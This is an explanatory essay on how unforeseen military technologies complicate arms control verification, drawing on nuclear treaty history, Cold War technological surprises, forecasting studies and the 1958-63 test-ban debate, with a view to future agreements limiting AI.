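# Unforeseen military technologies and arms control for AI

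## What is an unforeseen military technology, and why does it matter to arms control?

Arms control is agreement between states to limit weapons. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from a Washington think tank, defines it to cover agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. Examples include a ban on landmines and a cap on the number of missiles that two rivals may keep. In most such agreements, the drafters list what they want to limit, define it closely enough for both sides to recognise it, and settle how each side will check on the other.

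An unforeseen military technology is one that nobody anticipated when drafting an arms control agreement. The possibility of such a technology gives governments a second reason to fear signing. The familiar fear is that a rival will cheat by an identified route, meaning a way to gain military advantage in secret that analysts can describe beforehand, such as hiding missiles in a forest. The second fear is an unforeseen breakthrough, a weapon that isn't named in the agreement and that inspectors aren't looking for. Both fears also apply to agreements that would limit advanced AI, for which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) uses nuclear verification as a guide.

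### What the agreements protect

In 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wanted arms control agreements to make war less likely, and less destructive if it came (summarised in Nelson, 2018, *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*). They thought the best way to do both was to weaken each side's incentive to strike first. On this view, reducing the number of weapons is worthwhile only if it helps do that.

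Between nuclear powers, the incentive to strike first depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A side gains nothing by attacking first if it knows the other can retaliate whatever happens. But if it could carry out a successful counterforce strike, an attack that destroys the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used, it would have a reason to attack in a crisis. The other side would see this and have a reason to launch its missiles before losing them, even if neither side wanted a war. Analysts call a technology destabilising when it makes striking first more attractive or retaliation less certain.

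Whether a weapon is destabilising has little to do with its explosive power. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, told senators that heavy bombers are more stabilising than ballistic missiles because they fly too slowly to suit a first strike (U.S. Senate, *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty). Missile defences can be destabilising even though they kill nobody, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a counterforce strike. Schelling and Halperin therefore admired the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which came to allow each superpower a single defensive system. Missiles with several accurate warheads can also be destabilising, since one missile can threaten several silos. A contributor to The Foreign Service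 Journal (2020), a magazine for American diplomats, credits these missiles with pushing the two governments into the reduction talks of the 1980s.

Unforeseen technologies are a worry when they could have large military effects. An unlisted way of tracking submarines, for example, could undo a balance that had held for decades, whereas an unlisted rifle would surprise people but change very little.

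### Three degrees of ignorance

A state may be familiar with a weapon but not know that a rival is building it. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly built biological weapons after signing the convention that banned them, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as a front.

Ignorance is deeper when everyone knows the underlying principle but only one side has thought of a particular military use for it. Caterpillar tracks, armour plate and petrol engines were all in ordinary use before the British Army combined them in the first tanks, which went into battle in 1916.

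The deepest kind of ignorance is not knowing the scientific principle behind a weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and then assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. A foreign diplomat drafting a disarmament treaty in 1936 would have had no reason to mention uranium.

Only unexpected uses and unknown principles are hard to list. A familiar weapon built in secret is still an identified route, because drafters can name it and intelligence agencies know roughly what to look for. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme shocked the West, but biological weapons were already on the list.

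These distinctions are not always clear. An imaginative person can list some of the unexpected uses, and a breakthrough can also open an unforeseen path to a familiar weapon. For example, Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, lists conditions that would call for stricter verification, including any technical breakthrough that makes it easier to acquire bomb material in secret.

### Risk and uncertainty

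The two fears also differ in how far people can quantify them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. A company that insures ten thousand houses against fire faces risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn, but it knows about how many will, so it can set a price. Someone who invests in an invention without precedent faces uncertainty.

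If a government knew the probabilities, it could calculate its expected loss from a given form of cheating. The expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, where p is the chance that the rival tries it, d is the chance of catching the rival in time, and L is the damage if the cheating succeeds. If p is 0.2, d is 0.9 and L is 100, the expected loss is 2. Better inspections that raise d to 0.95 would halve that loss, which gives the government some idea of what the improvement is worth.

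Governments rarely have such numbers, which is Nelson's main complaint about risk-based thinking in arms control. Negotiators depend on intelligence estimates, and Fetter's example shows how uncertain these can be. In 1992 the CIA put the Russian stockpile at 30,000 nuclear weapons, plus or minus 5,000. Russia's atomic energy minister later said that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which cast doubt on the estimate, even though nuclear warheads are about as thoroughly listed as any weapon could be. There is plenty of uncertainty about both cheating and surprises, so it would be wrong to treat only cheating as something analysts can calculate.

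Uncertainty about surprises is worse than uncertainty about hidden warheads. Evidence can narrow down p, d and L for the warheads, but nobody can say what would cause the damage L in the case of an unforeseen breakthrough. The textbook decision theory that Nelson describes begins with an exhaustive list of the possible states of the world, and an analyst can't list a weapon that nobody has foreseen. The best an analyst can do is add a line for "something else" and attach a guess to it, perhaps based on the record of past surprises.

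People handle this kind of gap in knowledge badly. Nelson cites Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment about an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer a bet with stated odds to a bet on the urn, even when the stated odds are no better. A government that thinks this way may see signing a treaty as the bet with unknown odds and refusing as the bet with known odds. For unforeseen weapons, that would be a mistake, because a rival's scientists can keep inventing whether or not anyone signs.

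### Nitze's test

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. States do this partly through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, and partly through data exchanges and on-site inspections. Verification takes technical skill to design and diplomatic skill to negotiate. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), published by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, warns that the current stall in arms control may leave future negotiators less capable.

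No verification system catches everything. The preface to Krass's 1985 book on the subject, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, therefore focuses on how much evasion would matter militarily. The standard US answer came from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms adviser, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1988. According to the official record, Nitze defined effective verification as being sure that, if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would find out early enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A militarily significant violation is cheating large enough to change the balance of forces before the other side can respond.

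Nitze conceded at the January 1988 hearing that the Soviets might still hide some missiles, according to a newspaper report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988). He argued that a secret force big enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and that without flight tests the Soviets would trust it less each year. Senator Jesse Helms was unconvinced and cited intelligence data suggesting up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 the Soviets had declared, but he and Nitze both knew which weapons to count.

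New START shows how the test applies to a listed violation, loading extra warheads onto missiles. Inspectors could visit bases for deployed weapons up to ten times a year, and at a missile base they could choose one missile and see how many warheads it carried. The committee reasoned that inspectors were more likely to detect larger violations. If a fraction f of the missiles carries extra warheads and inspectors choose at random, the chance of finding at least one such missile in n inspections is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With ten inspections, that chance is 18% when 2% of the missiles are in violation, 65% when 10% are, and 97% when 30% are. Over three years of inspections, the 65% chance rises to 96%. Real inspections are messier, because some missiles are away on patrol or at sea, but they still fit the pattern Nitze wanted, in which inspectors would usually find large violations before long, though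 they might miss small ones.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the committee that additional Russian warheads would have little or no effect on America's second-strike capability, since submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. If Russia cheated, the United States could put more submarines and bombers on alert and load warheads from storage. The committee judged the treaty effectively verifiable based on this and other evidence, some of it classified. It also noted that Nitze's definition leaves out the violations that good verification deters.

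Even a listed violation can fail the test. When the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons convention, the committee recalled, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for attacks in the event of war. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) treats an effective response as a separate requirement and wants remedies that can reverse the damage in time. Fetter adds that the thresholds vary. In a world without nuclear weapons, he writes, nobody can say in general whether one hidden warhead or a hundred would be significant, or whether a day's warning or a year's would be timely, because the answers depend on defences, alliances and politics. He suggests first working out what verification can achieve, and then what political conditions would make that enough.

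Almost every term in Nitze's test is undefined for an unforeseen breakthrough. The rival may not have exceeded any limit, since the drafters set none. Inspectors have nothing to count, so f and n have no meaning, and an inspector could see the decisive object without recognizing it. Fetter could express his doubt about military significance in warheads, but an unforeseen weapon has no such unit. Timeliness depends on how long the weapon takes to go from first visible sign to deployment and on how long a countermeasure takes, and nobody can estimate either without knowing what the weapon is. It is therefore misleading to say that a treaty "fails" Nitze's test for unforeseen weapons, because the test has no clear meaning there and any treaty that works from a list would get the same result.

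A defender of the test could broaden it by asking whether we would notice any large shift in the military balance, whatever its cause, in time to recover. That is a reasonable question, and officials had a partial answer in 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told the committee that he took comfort from a hedge against technical failure and geopolitical surprise, and a Pentagon colleague described the stored warheads as insurance against "adverse technical developments". How much the warheads would help depends on the surprise. Spare warheads for submarines would help against many new weapons, but hardly at all against one that finds the submarines. In any case, the broadened test measures a country's forces and intelligence services, and the country would need to pass it even without a treaty.

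### Signing compared with not signing

The legal scholar Richard Bilder, whom Nelson quotes, held that uncertainty about an agreement makes joining it risky only if, on the most pessimistic assumptions, the state could end up worse off than if it had stayed out. Cheating by an identified route clearly creates such a risk, because a country that has scrapped its missiles while its rival hid some is worse off than one that scrapped nothing. That risk has to be weighed against the treaty's benefits. Chilton said that without New START, Russia would face no limits and the United States would have no insight into Russian forces, so American planners would have to guess and would build too little or too much.

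The effect of signing a treaty is harder to judge for an unforeseen breakthrough, because the rival may find the new weapon whether or not the treaty is signed. Signing increases the danger if it shrinks the forces that would have absorbed the surprise, or if it pushes the rival's scientists towards whatever the treaty doesn't restrict. It reduces the danger if inspections happen to reveal more of what the rival is working on, or if the agreement limits the means by which people invent new weapons. A treaty on missile silos hardly limits those means, but a treaty on AI might limit them a good deal if AI systems come to do much of the inventing. A government deciding whether to sign therefore has to compare signing with not signing twice, once for cheating by identified routes and once for unforeseen breakthroughs.

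## How often have new weapons surprised rivals, and how well have forecasts done?

Several times in the last century, a country had a weapon, or a way of finding its rival's weapons, that the rival didn't know about or badly underestimated. Governments have also spent years worrying about weapons that turned out not to exist. A few researchers have checked how many old forecasts of military technology came true.

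### Five surprises

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that the body needs to control its muscles, and a few drops on the skin can kill. Germany kept the discovery secret and from 1942 produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. A captured German chemist told British interrogators about it in 1943, but nobody acted on their report. The Allies did not understand what Germany had until April 1945, when they captured shells filled with tabun.

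Germany had a head start of more than eight years in nerve agents, for which its enemies had no antidote, but gained nothing from it. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. German chemists had noticed that American journals no longer mentioned related compounds and took this for military secrecy, but the Americans were apparently just protecting their insecticide research.

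A similar silence suggested to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, correctly, that American and British physicists were building an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet intelligence already had a secret British report on the subject, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on details of the design. Stalin was therefore not surprised by the bomb in August 1945, though Japan and most of the American public were.

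The principle behind the atomic bomb had been public since early 1939, when German chemists published the discovery of fission. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that same year that Germany might build such a weapon. According to the Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Roosevelt first responded by spending $6,000 a year to study the problem. The United States later held a monopoly on the bomb for four years but misjudged when it would end. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

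The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is closer to today's fears about second-strike capability. From the 1950s the navy laid microphones on the ocean floor and searched the recordings for the steady tones of submarine machinery. Soviet commanders knew that an enemy could listen for their submarines, but they don't seem to have known how far away the Americans could hear them until John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, began selling them secrets in 1967. The Soviet Union then built quieter submarines, later using machine tools that Japanese and Norwegian firms had sold it illegally. For more than a decade, steady improvements to a familiar technique gave the United States an advantage against the forces that were supposed to survive a first strike.

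The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a front organisation for its biological weapons programme, in the 1970s. Western governments grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military site in 1979, but they didn't learn the programme's scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The Defense Science Board accuses the United States of two decades of inattention. It's hard to say what the Soviets gained, since they never used the weapons in war and couldn't openly threaten anyone with a programme they denied having.

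Americans had worried about a Soviet lead in biological weapons much earlier. Lehman (2016), in *“Sputnik-like” Events*, describes how Soviet success in space made reports of a massive germ programme more believable and raised fears of a "bug gap". But Soviet microbiology was weak at the time because of Stalin's purges, and the major modernisation came several years later.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, surprised the public far more than the experts. Both superpowers had announced plans to launch a satellite, and Sputnik had no immediate military use. But the US government was so sure of its Vanguard rocket that it had told a competing Army team to stop work, and it hadn't prepared anyone for coming second. That December, a Vanguard rocket blew up on the pad in the first launch attempt. The Soviet Union gained prestige and, Lehman thinks, enough confidence to take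 greater risks in Berlin and Cuba. The United States responded on a scale that nobody had anticipated. Its first missile submarines went on patrol in 1960, about five years earlier than a new design would have allowed, and its nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, though Sputnik was only one of the causes.

Under the three degrees of ignorance, Biopreparat counts as a familiar weapon built in secret, and submarine tracking as an unexpectedly good use of a familiar principle. Only nerve agents, and the atomic bomb before 1939, depended on science that the other side lacked. Sputnik and the Soviet bomb test are hard to classify because the Americans knew what the Soviets were building and were wrong only about the date.

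Five famous cases can't show how often new weapons surprise rivals, because historians remember the dramatic surprises and a state that never needed its secret weapon may still be keeping it secret. But these five surprises achieved strikingly little. Only the atomic bomb brought its owner a quick victory, over a country that was already losing. Inspectors uncovered none of these secrets, and the longest-kept ones came out through captured shells, spies and a defector.

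The Defense Science Board worked from a longer list of 18 surprises to the United States, from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite weapon. Most were attacks or political shocks, and only a handful were new weapons. The board concluded that in nearly every case someone had foreseen the event, and that American ignorance of a new technology was uncommon. This is only slightly reassuring, because investigators can usually find somebody who predicted a disaster after it happens, and treaty drafters can't work out what to ban from a correct warning mixed in with hundreds of equally plausible wrong ones.

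### A weapon that never arrived

In May 1977 the trade journal Aviation Week (1977) reported that the Soviet Union might soon have a beam weapon "capable of neutralizing the entire United States ballistic missile force". The weapon would fire charged particles at incoming warheads. If the report had been right, this unforeseen breakthrough would have taken away most of America's ability to retaliate. Much of the case came from Major General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of Air Force intelligence and had been making it inside the government for years.

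The evidence came largely from satellite observations of a site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares what Keegan's supporters thought they saw with what visitors found when they toured the site in September 1992. The Soviets had been testing nuclear rocket engines there. The supposed accelerator hall, 700 feet long with concrete walls ten feet thick, was a building for testing reactors. The huge underground steel spheres, which some officials thought would store energy from nuclear explosions, were tanks for liquid hydrogen. The rings of sensors that seemed meant to track a beam were measuring radiation.

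Pike blames a preference for worst-case assessments, especially among people whose programmes stood to gain. He also finds the mistake understandable, because the United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme, and the Soviets hadn't announced one and timed their tests for when no American satellite could observe them. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested rockets as an explanation.

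Most senior officials rejected Keegan's claim at the time. The Pentagon called the possibility "remote", according to The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977). Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that a single worst-case assumption may be right, but a conclusion that needs a whole group of them never is. He overstated his case, but each added uncertain assumption does make a conclusion less likely. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

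Aviation Week's editors asked why anyone should believe eminent physicists who were sceptical, when Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research in the Second World War, had once dismissed intercontinental missiles as impossible. Experts do make such mistakes, but the same argument would support any imaginable weapon, so it doesn't help in deciding which ones to worry about.

Keegan lost the argument, but Pike credits the uproar with giving the Carter administration the political impetus to expand research on beam weapons. Work began on a chemical laser in 1978, a targeting system in 1979 and large optics in 1980, and these projects fed into the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. That programme spent roughly $30 billion in its first decade, though nobody can say how much of the spending resulted from the false alarm. The mystery also lasted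 15 years, until a visit to the site resolved it. An agreement that allowed visits to puzzling sites might have prevented a good deal of worry, whatever its effect on real weapons.

The "missile gap" was probably a more expensive mistake. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Lehman thinks this belief may have decided the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. This false alarm concerned a type of weapon that was already well known.

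### Hiding a weapon or showing it

How often new weapons surprise rivals also depends on whether their owners want to keep them secret. A secret weapon may be more effective in war, but it can't deter anyone in peacetime. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, introduce this tradeoff using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks them, but haven't yet told anyone about it.

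The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, military assets that need secrecy to work. If a state reveals one, its rival can look for countermeasures, but if the state keeps it secret, the rival doesn't know the real balance of power and has no reason to make concessions. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt the rival could counter it. Most earlier scholars thought states would nearly always keep such capabilities secret.

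A simple formula shows why both conditions matter (the symbols aren't Green and Long's). Let G be the political gain from revealing a capability, V its value in war, q the chance that the rival counters the capability after learning of it, and s the share of its value that the owner could recover by other means. The owner should reveal the capability if G is greater than the expected loss, q × V × (1 − s). Suppose G is 10, V is 100 and q is 0.5. If a substitute could recover 90% of the value, the expected loss is 5 and the owner should reveal the capability. Without a substitute, the expected loss rises to 50 and the owner should keep it secret.

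Submarine tracking had no easy substitute, and the Soviets did respond once they understood the problem, so the navy had good reason to say little. The US Air Force flew the F-117, a stealth aircraft that is hard to see on radar, in secret for most of the 1980s but acknowledged it in 1988. Its designers relied on mathematics that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in 1962. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and the B-2 stealth bomber among its case studies of how a government can deliberately reveal weapons for strategic effect.

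A state can cause a false alarm about a weapon on purpose. The Homing Overlay Experiment was a series of US missile-defence tests in the early 1980s. The Pentagon planned to fake a hit in the early tests so that the Soviets would overestimate the system, though congressional auditors later found that it had dropped the plan before the one test that succeeded.

Green and Long's argument is only partly reassuring for a government worried about surprise. Owners will reveal some breakthroughs for political gain, but they will tend to take the most care to hide weapons that are hard to replace and easy to counter. Those are the weapons a rival could do a lot about if it learned of them early.

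### Scoring old forecasts

If analysts could forecast new weapons well, drafters could put most of them on the list. The most careful test of such forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected predictions about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army project and a thriller, and condensed them into 81 statements. One statement was that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts.

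Ten senior Army scientists then graded the statements in their own fields. A statement counted as true if such a system had been fully tested, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. The scientists could give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually adopted the prevailing view, paying special attention to those who knew the field best.

The forecasts scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. Those about information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. When Kott and Perconti counted every statement that was at least half right as a success, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was 0.0044. They point to a similar gap in a 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications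 came true, compared with less than half of the others. Computers were steadily improving and getting cheaper, which may be why their progress was easier to predict.

These scores look better than they should. Some of the predictions were easy. A 1996 source forecast a stealthy cruise missile, but the US Air Force had been receiving such missiles since 1990. Other predictions contradicted each other. One was that airborne lasers would shoot down aircraft by 2020, and another was that no air or ground platform would have laser weapons, so the set was almost sure to contain a hit and a miss. However, Kott and Perconti reworded cautious predictions as definite ones, which probably lowered the scores. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and anything strictly naval or airborne, so the scores don't cover several of the fields that matter most to the nuclear balance.

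The largest share of the statements came from a book that Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, published in 2000. He was arguing against the idea, then popular in Washington, that a revolution in warfare was under way. He divided military technology into 29 categories and used basic physics, the technical literature and conversations with experts, some at weapons laboratories, to predict how far each would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improving by at most a few tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant doing important things on the battlefield that had been impossible before. O'Hanlon (2018) assessed his own predictions in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*.

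| Forecast in 2000 | Number of technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 raised to high |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 lowered to moderate, 1 raised to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 |

O'Hanlon got 19 out of 29 forecasts right, and he considers his general scepticism vindicated. Rating every technology "moderate" would have got 24 right, but it would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the three that changed most. O'Hanlon got two of those right and rated the third "high". Counting correct answers is therefore a poor way to judge a forecaster when a few technologies matter far more than the rest.

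O'Hanlon acknowledges two main failures, in robotics and cybersecurity. He examined technologies one at a time, so he underestimated what would happen when small, cheap computers were built into everything, including drones. He also expected computers to improve enormously but didn't adequately foresee how vulnerable armed forces would become by depending on them. He thinks that vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period, but it had no row among the 29 in his table. Partly because of these failures, he thought the next two decades might bring faster change, and O'Hanlon (2022) again expected that change to extend into AI.

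Such tests, as designed, can't detect a technology that no forecaster named. Kott and Perconti measured the share of forecasts that came true, H / (H + F), where H is the number of correct forecasts and F the number of false ones. A government worried about surprise needs to know the share of new technologies that someone had forecast, H / (H + M), where M is the number that no one forecast. The first ratio can be 0.76 whether M is zero or a thousand. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the more profound limitation of their study, and say that a missed technology is just as serious as a false prediction.

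Researchers could estimate M by listing the important military technologies of 2020 and searching old forecasts for each one. They would have to decide how precise a forecast must be to count. "Computers will matter" is surely too vague to count as a forecast of cyberattacks on weapons, but a general warning about network security might count. The list would also omit any technology that was still secret in 2020, and those are the ones treaty drafters would most like to know about.

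### How governments prepare

In response to Sputnik, President Eisenhower's administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in February 1958. A DARPA spokeswoman told SpaceNews that the agency's mission since then had been to prevent technological surprise, and that it pays outside researchers to take on high-risk projects. According to Lehman, a country that takes risks at the frontier has a better idea of what is possible, and more options when a rival gets there first. But DARPA also aims to create surprises for America's enemies, and a rival watching its work can't easily tell which purpose a project serves.

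The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) proposed a method for the Defense Intelligence Agency to decide which technologies to watch. Analysts first identify the most important American capabilities, then the new technologies that could threaten them and the signs that an adversary is pursuing one. They assess each technology by how hard it is to obtain, how far an adversary has got with it and how much damage it could do. They then rank the technologies and tell intelligence collectors what to look for.

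The committee borrowed four labels, modelled on weather forecasts, to describe an adversary's progress. "Futures" means that analysts think a threat is possible but have no sign of it yet. "Watch" means that they are monitoring publications and communications for breakthroughs, "warning" means that there are signs of a prototype, and "alert" means that a known adversary has a working capability. The committee preferred these stages to predicted dates, which it said are almost always wrong.

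Starting from one's own capabilities is sensible, because a navy doesn't need to know how someone might find its submarines to ask what would happen if they did. But in the next step, analysts still have to name a technology. The National Research Council admitted that listing important technologies is fairly easy, but picking out the few that would change the balance is much harder, and foreseeing new combinations is harder still. It reprinted a list of technologies likely to affect national security by 2015, which a panel had drawn up for a CIA-sponsored study in 2001. The list had gene therapy and nanotechnology in its top tier and no entry for drones or cyberattacks.

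The Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon's main failure was in deciding which warnings to act on, so it recommended a new office to sift through possible surprises, study the worst few in depth and give senior leaders options. It also wanted more use of red teams, groups that play the adversary, and faster ways to get new equipment to troops. The board said that preventing surprise was unrealistic and that the Pentagon should hedge against the greater dangers and respond quickly to the rest.

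Robert McNamara's Pentagon had taken hedging much further in the 1960s. Its planners tested American nuclear forces against the Soviet threat that intelligence agencies expected and a "greater than expected" threat, in which the Soviets did better than the estimates in several ways at once. Under either threat, enough American weapons had to survive and get through to destroy about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The planners could do this without knowing exactly what the Soviets would invent, as long as they guessed how much worse the threat could get.

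Such a hedge can be expensive. Suppose 400 warheads must reach their targets. If planners expect half of their warheads to survive a first strike and 80% of the survivors to get past the defences, they need 1,000. If they assume a greater than expected threat that cuts those figures to 30% and 50%, they need almost 2,700. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara acknowledged that the United States had more weapons than it needed because in 1961 it had hedged against a larger Soviet build-up than the one that occurred.

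One of the main hedges was to put several warheads on each missile, so that enough would get through even if the Soviets built a large missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed most of the need for this in 1972, but the United States kept the new missiles. The Soviet Union then built its own, and by the end of the 1970s American officials worried that these could destroy US missile silos in a first strike.

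## How did the nuclear test-ban debate weigh known and unknown gains from secret testing?

From 1958 to 1963, American officials and scientists argued over whether to stop testing nuclear weapons when they couldn't be sure the Soviet Union would stop too. Some tried to work out what the Soviets could gain from particular secret tests, while others thought the greater danger was a discovery nobody could predict. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in Geneva in the autumn of 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. This moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

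### Teller and Bethe

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued against a complete test ban in *The Goal of Peace*, a speech published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1960. He disliked the word "tests" because it suggested that scientists were only checking a device whose properties they knew. He said they were performing experiments whose results they couldn't predict, and that they often learned more from the failures. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had just boasted of a "fantastic" new weapon. Teller said there were surely many possibilities "of which none of us has thought", and asked how disarmament could work when nobody knew what the inspectors should inspect.

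Teller also named some gains he could foresee. Further tests would produce smaller warheads, which would allow smaller rockets and mobile bases that could survive a first strike. They would also improve the battlefield nuclear weapons he wanted for defending America's allies. He conceded that the United States could build a secure retaliatory force from the designs it already had, but thought that would cost many billions of dollars more.

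Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wanted a test ban. In early 1958 he chaired a government panel that compared how a ban would affect American and Soviet weapons, and that April President Eisenhower's science advisers concluded that stopping tests would help preserve an American lead. In a January 1962 speech quoted in N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*, Bethe said there was "very little to learn" from more tests. He also debated Teller in *The future of nuclear tests* (Bethe and Teller, 1961), where each made his case and then replied to the other.

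Neither man could prove his main point. Bethe knew the physics as well as anyone, but his claim that there was "very little to learn" was a forecast about discoveries nobody had made yet. Teller could point to 15 years of steady improvement, which showed that testing made weapons better but not that the next discovery would upset the military balance.

Arguments about a particular weapon were easier to settle. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton version of a bomb that its scientists had designed for 100 megatons. In 1964 the Federation of American Scientists published a review in which weapons scientists examined misgivings about a ban on atmospheric tests, using the 100-megaton bomb as their case study. Naming the weapon helps because its effects can be calculated. The area destroyed by a blast grows with the two-thirds power of the explosive energy, so a 100-megaton bomb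 destroys about 4.6 times the area that a 10-megaton bomb does, which is less than half of what ten 10-megaton bombs could destroy.

### Why small tests looked like earthquakes

An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of miles away, but so do many earthquakes. In 1958 scientists had only one promising way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every seismograph should first record a movement away from the source. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some seismographs first record a movement away from the source and others a movement towards it. But background noise in the Earth's crust can hide the first movement of a weak signal, so the method works well only if the explosion is large or the seismographs are close together.

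Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that a network of stations could identify underground explosions above 5 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They had data from only one American underground test. The United States carried out about half a dozen more that autumn, and according to Teller the results raised the smallest identifiable explosion to 20 kilotons. American scientists then found that extra equipment might lower it to about 10 kilotons.

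Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who had written a book with Teller, made the problem worse when he worked out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. If the cavity is big enough, the blast mostly compresses the air inside, and the surrounding rock springs back instead of cracking. Teller said this could make an explosion look a hundred times smaller, and that a state could hide even 100 kilotons this way at a reasonable cost.

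Muffling works, but less well than Teller expected. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that the largest measured reduction in seismic signal was by a factor of about 70, in a 0.38-kiloton American test in 1966. That test took place in a salt cavity created by an earlier nuclear explosion. A larger Soviet test in 1976 reduced the signal by a factor of only 10 to 20, and nobody has tried a muffled nuclear explosion in hard rock. Even if Teller's figure were right, a 100-kiloton test would look like a 1-kiloton test, which today's seismographs would easily detect.

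The scientists' technical judgments tended to fit their governments' interests. According to an article from the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics & Society, Soviet scientists in 1958 always rated detection as more powerful than the Americans did, which suited a Soviet government that wanted few inspections. Washington was divided too. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with both Bethe and Teller, reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had the most doubts of any agency about a ban, and the President's science advisers had the fewest. Jacobson and Stein thought a scientist could honestly give a wide range of answers to such uncertain questions, depending partly on his politics and on how someone put the question.

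Research that should have narrowed the disagreement also caused suspicion. In 1960 the United States planned a series of small nuclear explosions to improve detection. The Soviets objected that the Americans might use them to develop battlefield weapons, and demanded to see inside the devices. The United States then offered to take the devices from a shared pool of outdated weapons that both sides could open. Jacobson and Stein note that this offer would have shown its main adversary secrets that it kept from most of its allies. The Soviets refused to contribute any weapons, and the United States postponed the explosions.

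### Three inspections or seven

When seismographs couldn't identify a tremor, inspectors could visit the site and look for signs of a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in July 1960. The United States asked for 20 in its 1961 draft treaty but had lowered its request to seven by early 1963, when the Soviet Union was again offering three.

Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, not seismological findings, according to an article in War on the Rocks. American officials needed enough inspections to persuade the Senate that cheating would be risky, while the Soviets worried that inspectors would spy. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the United States and Britain pressed for an international inspection system.

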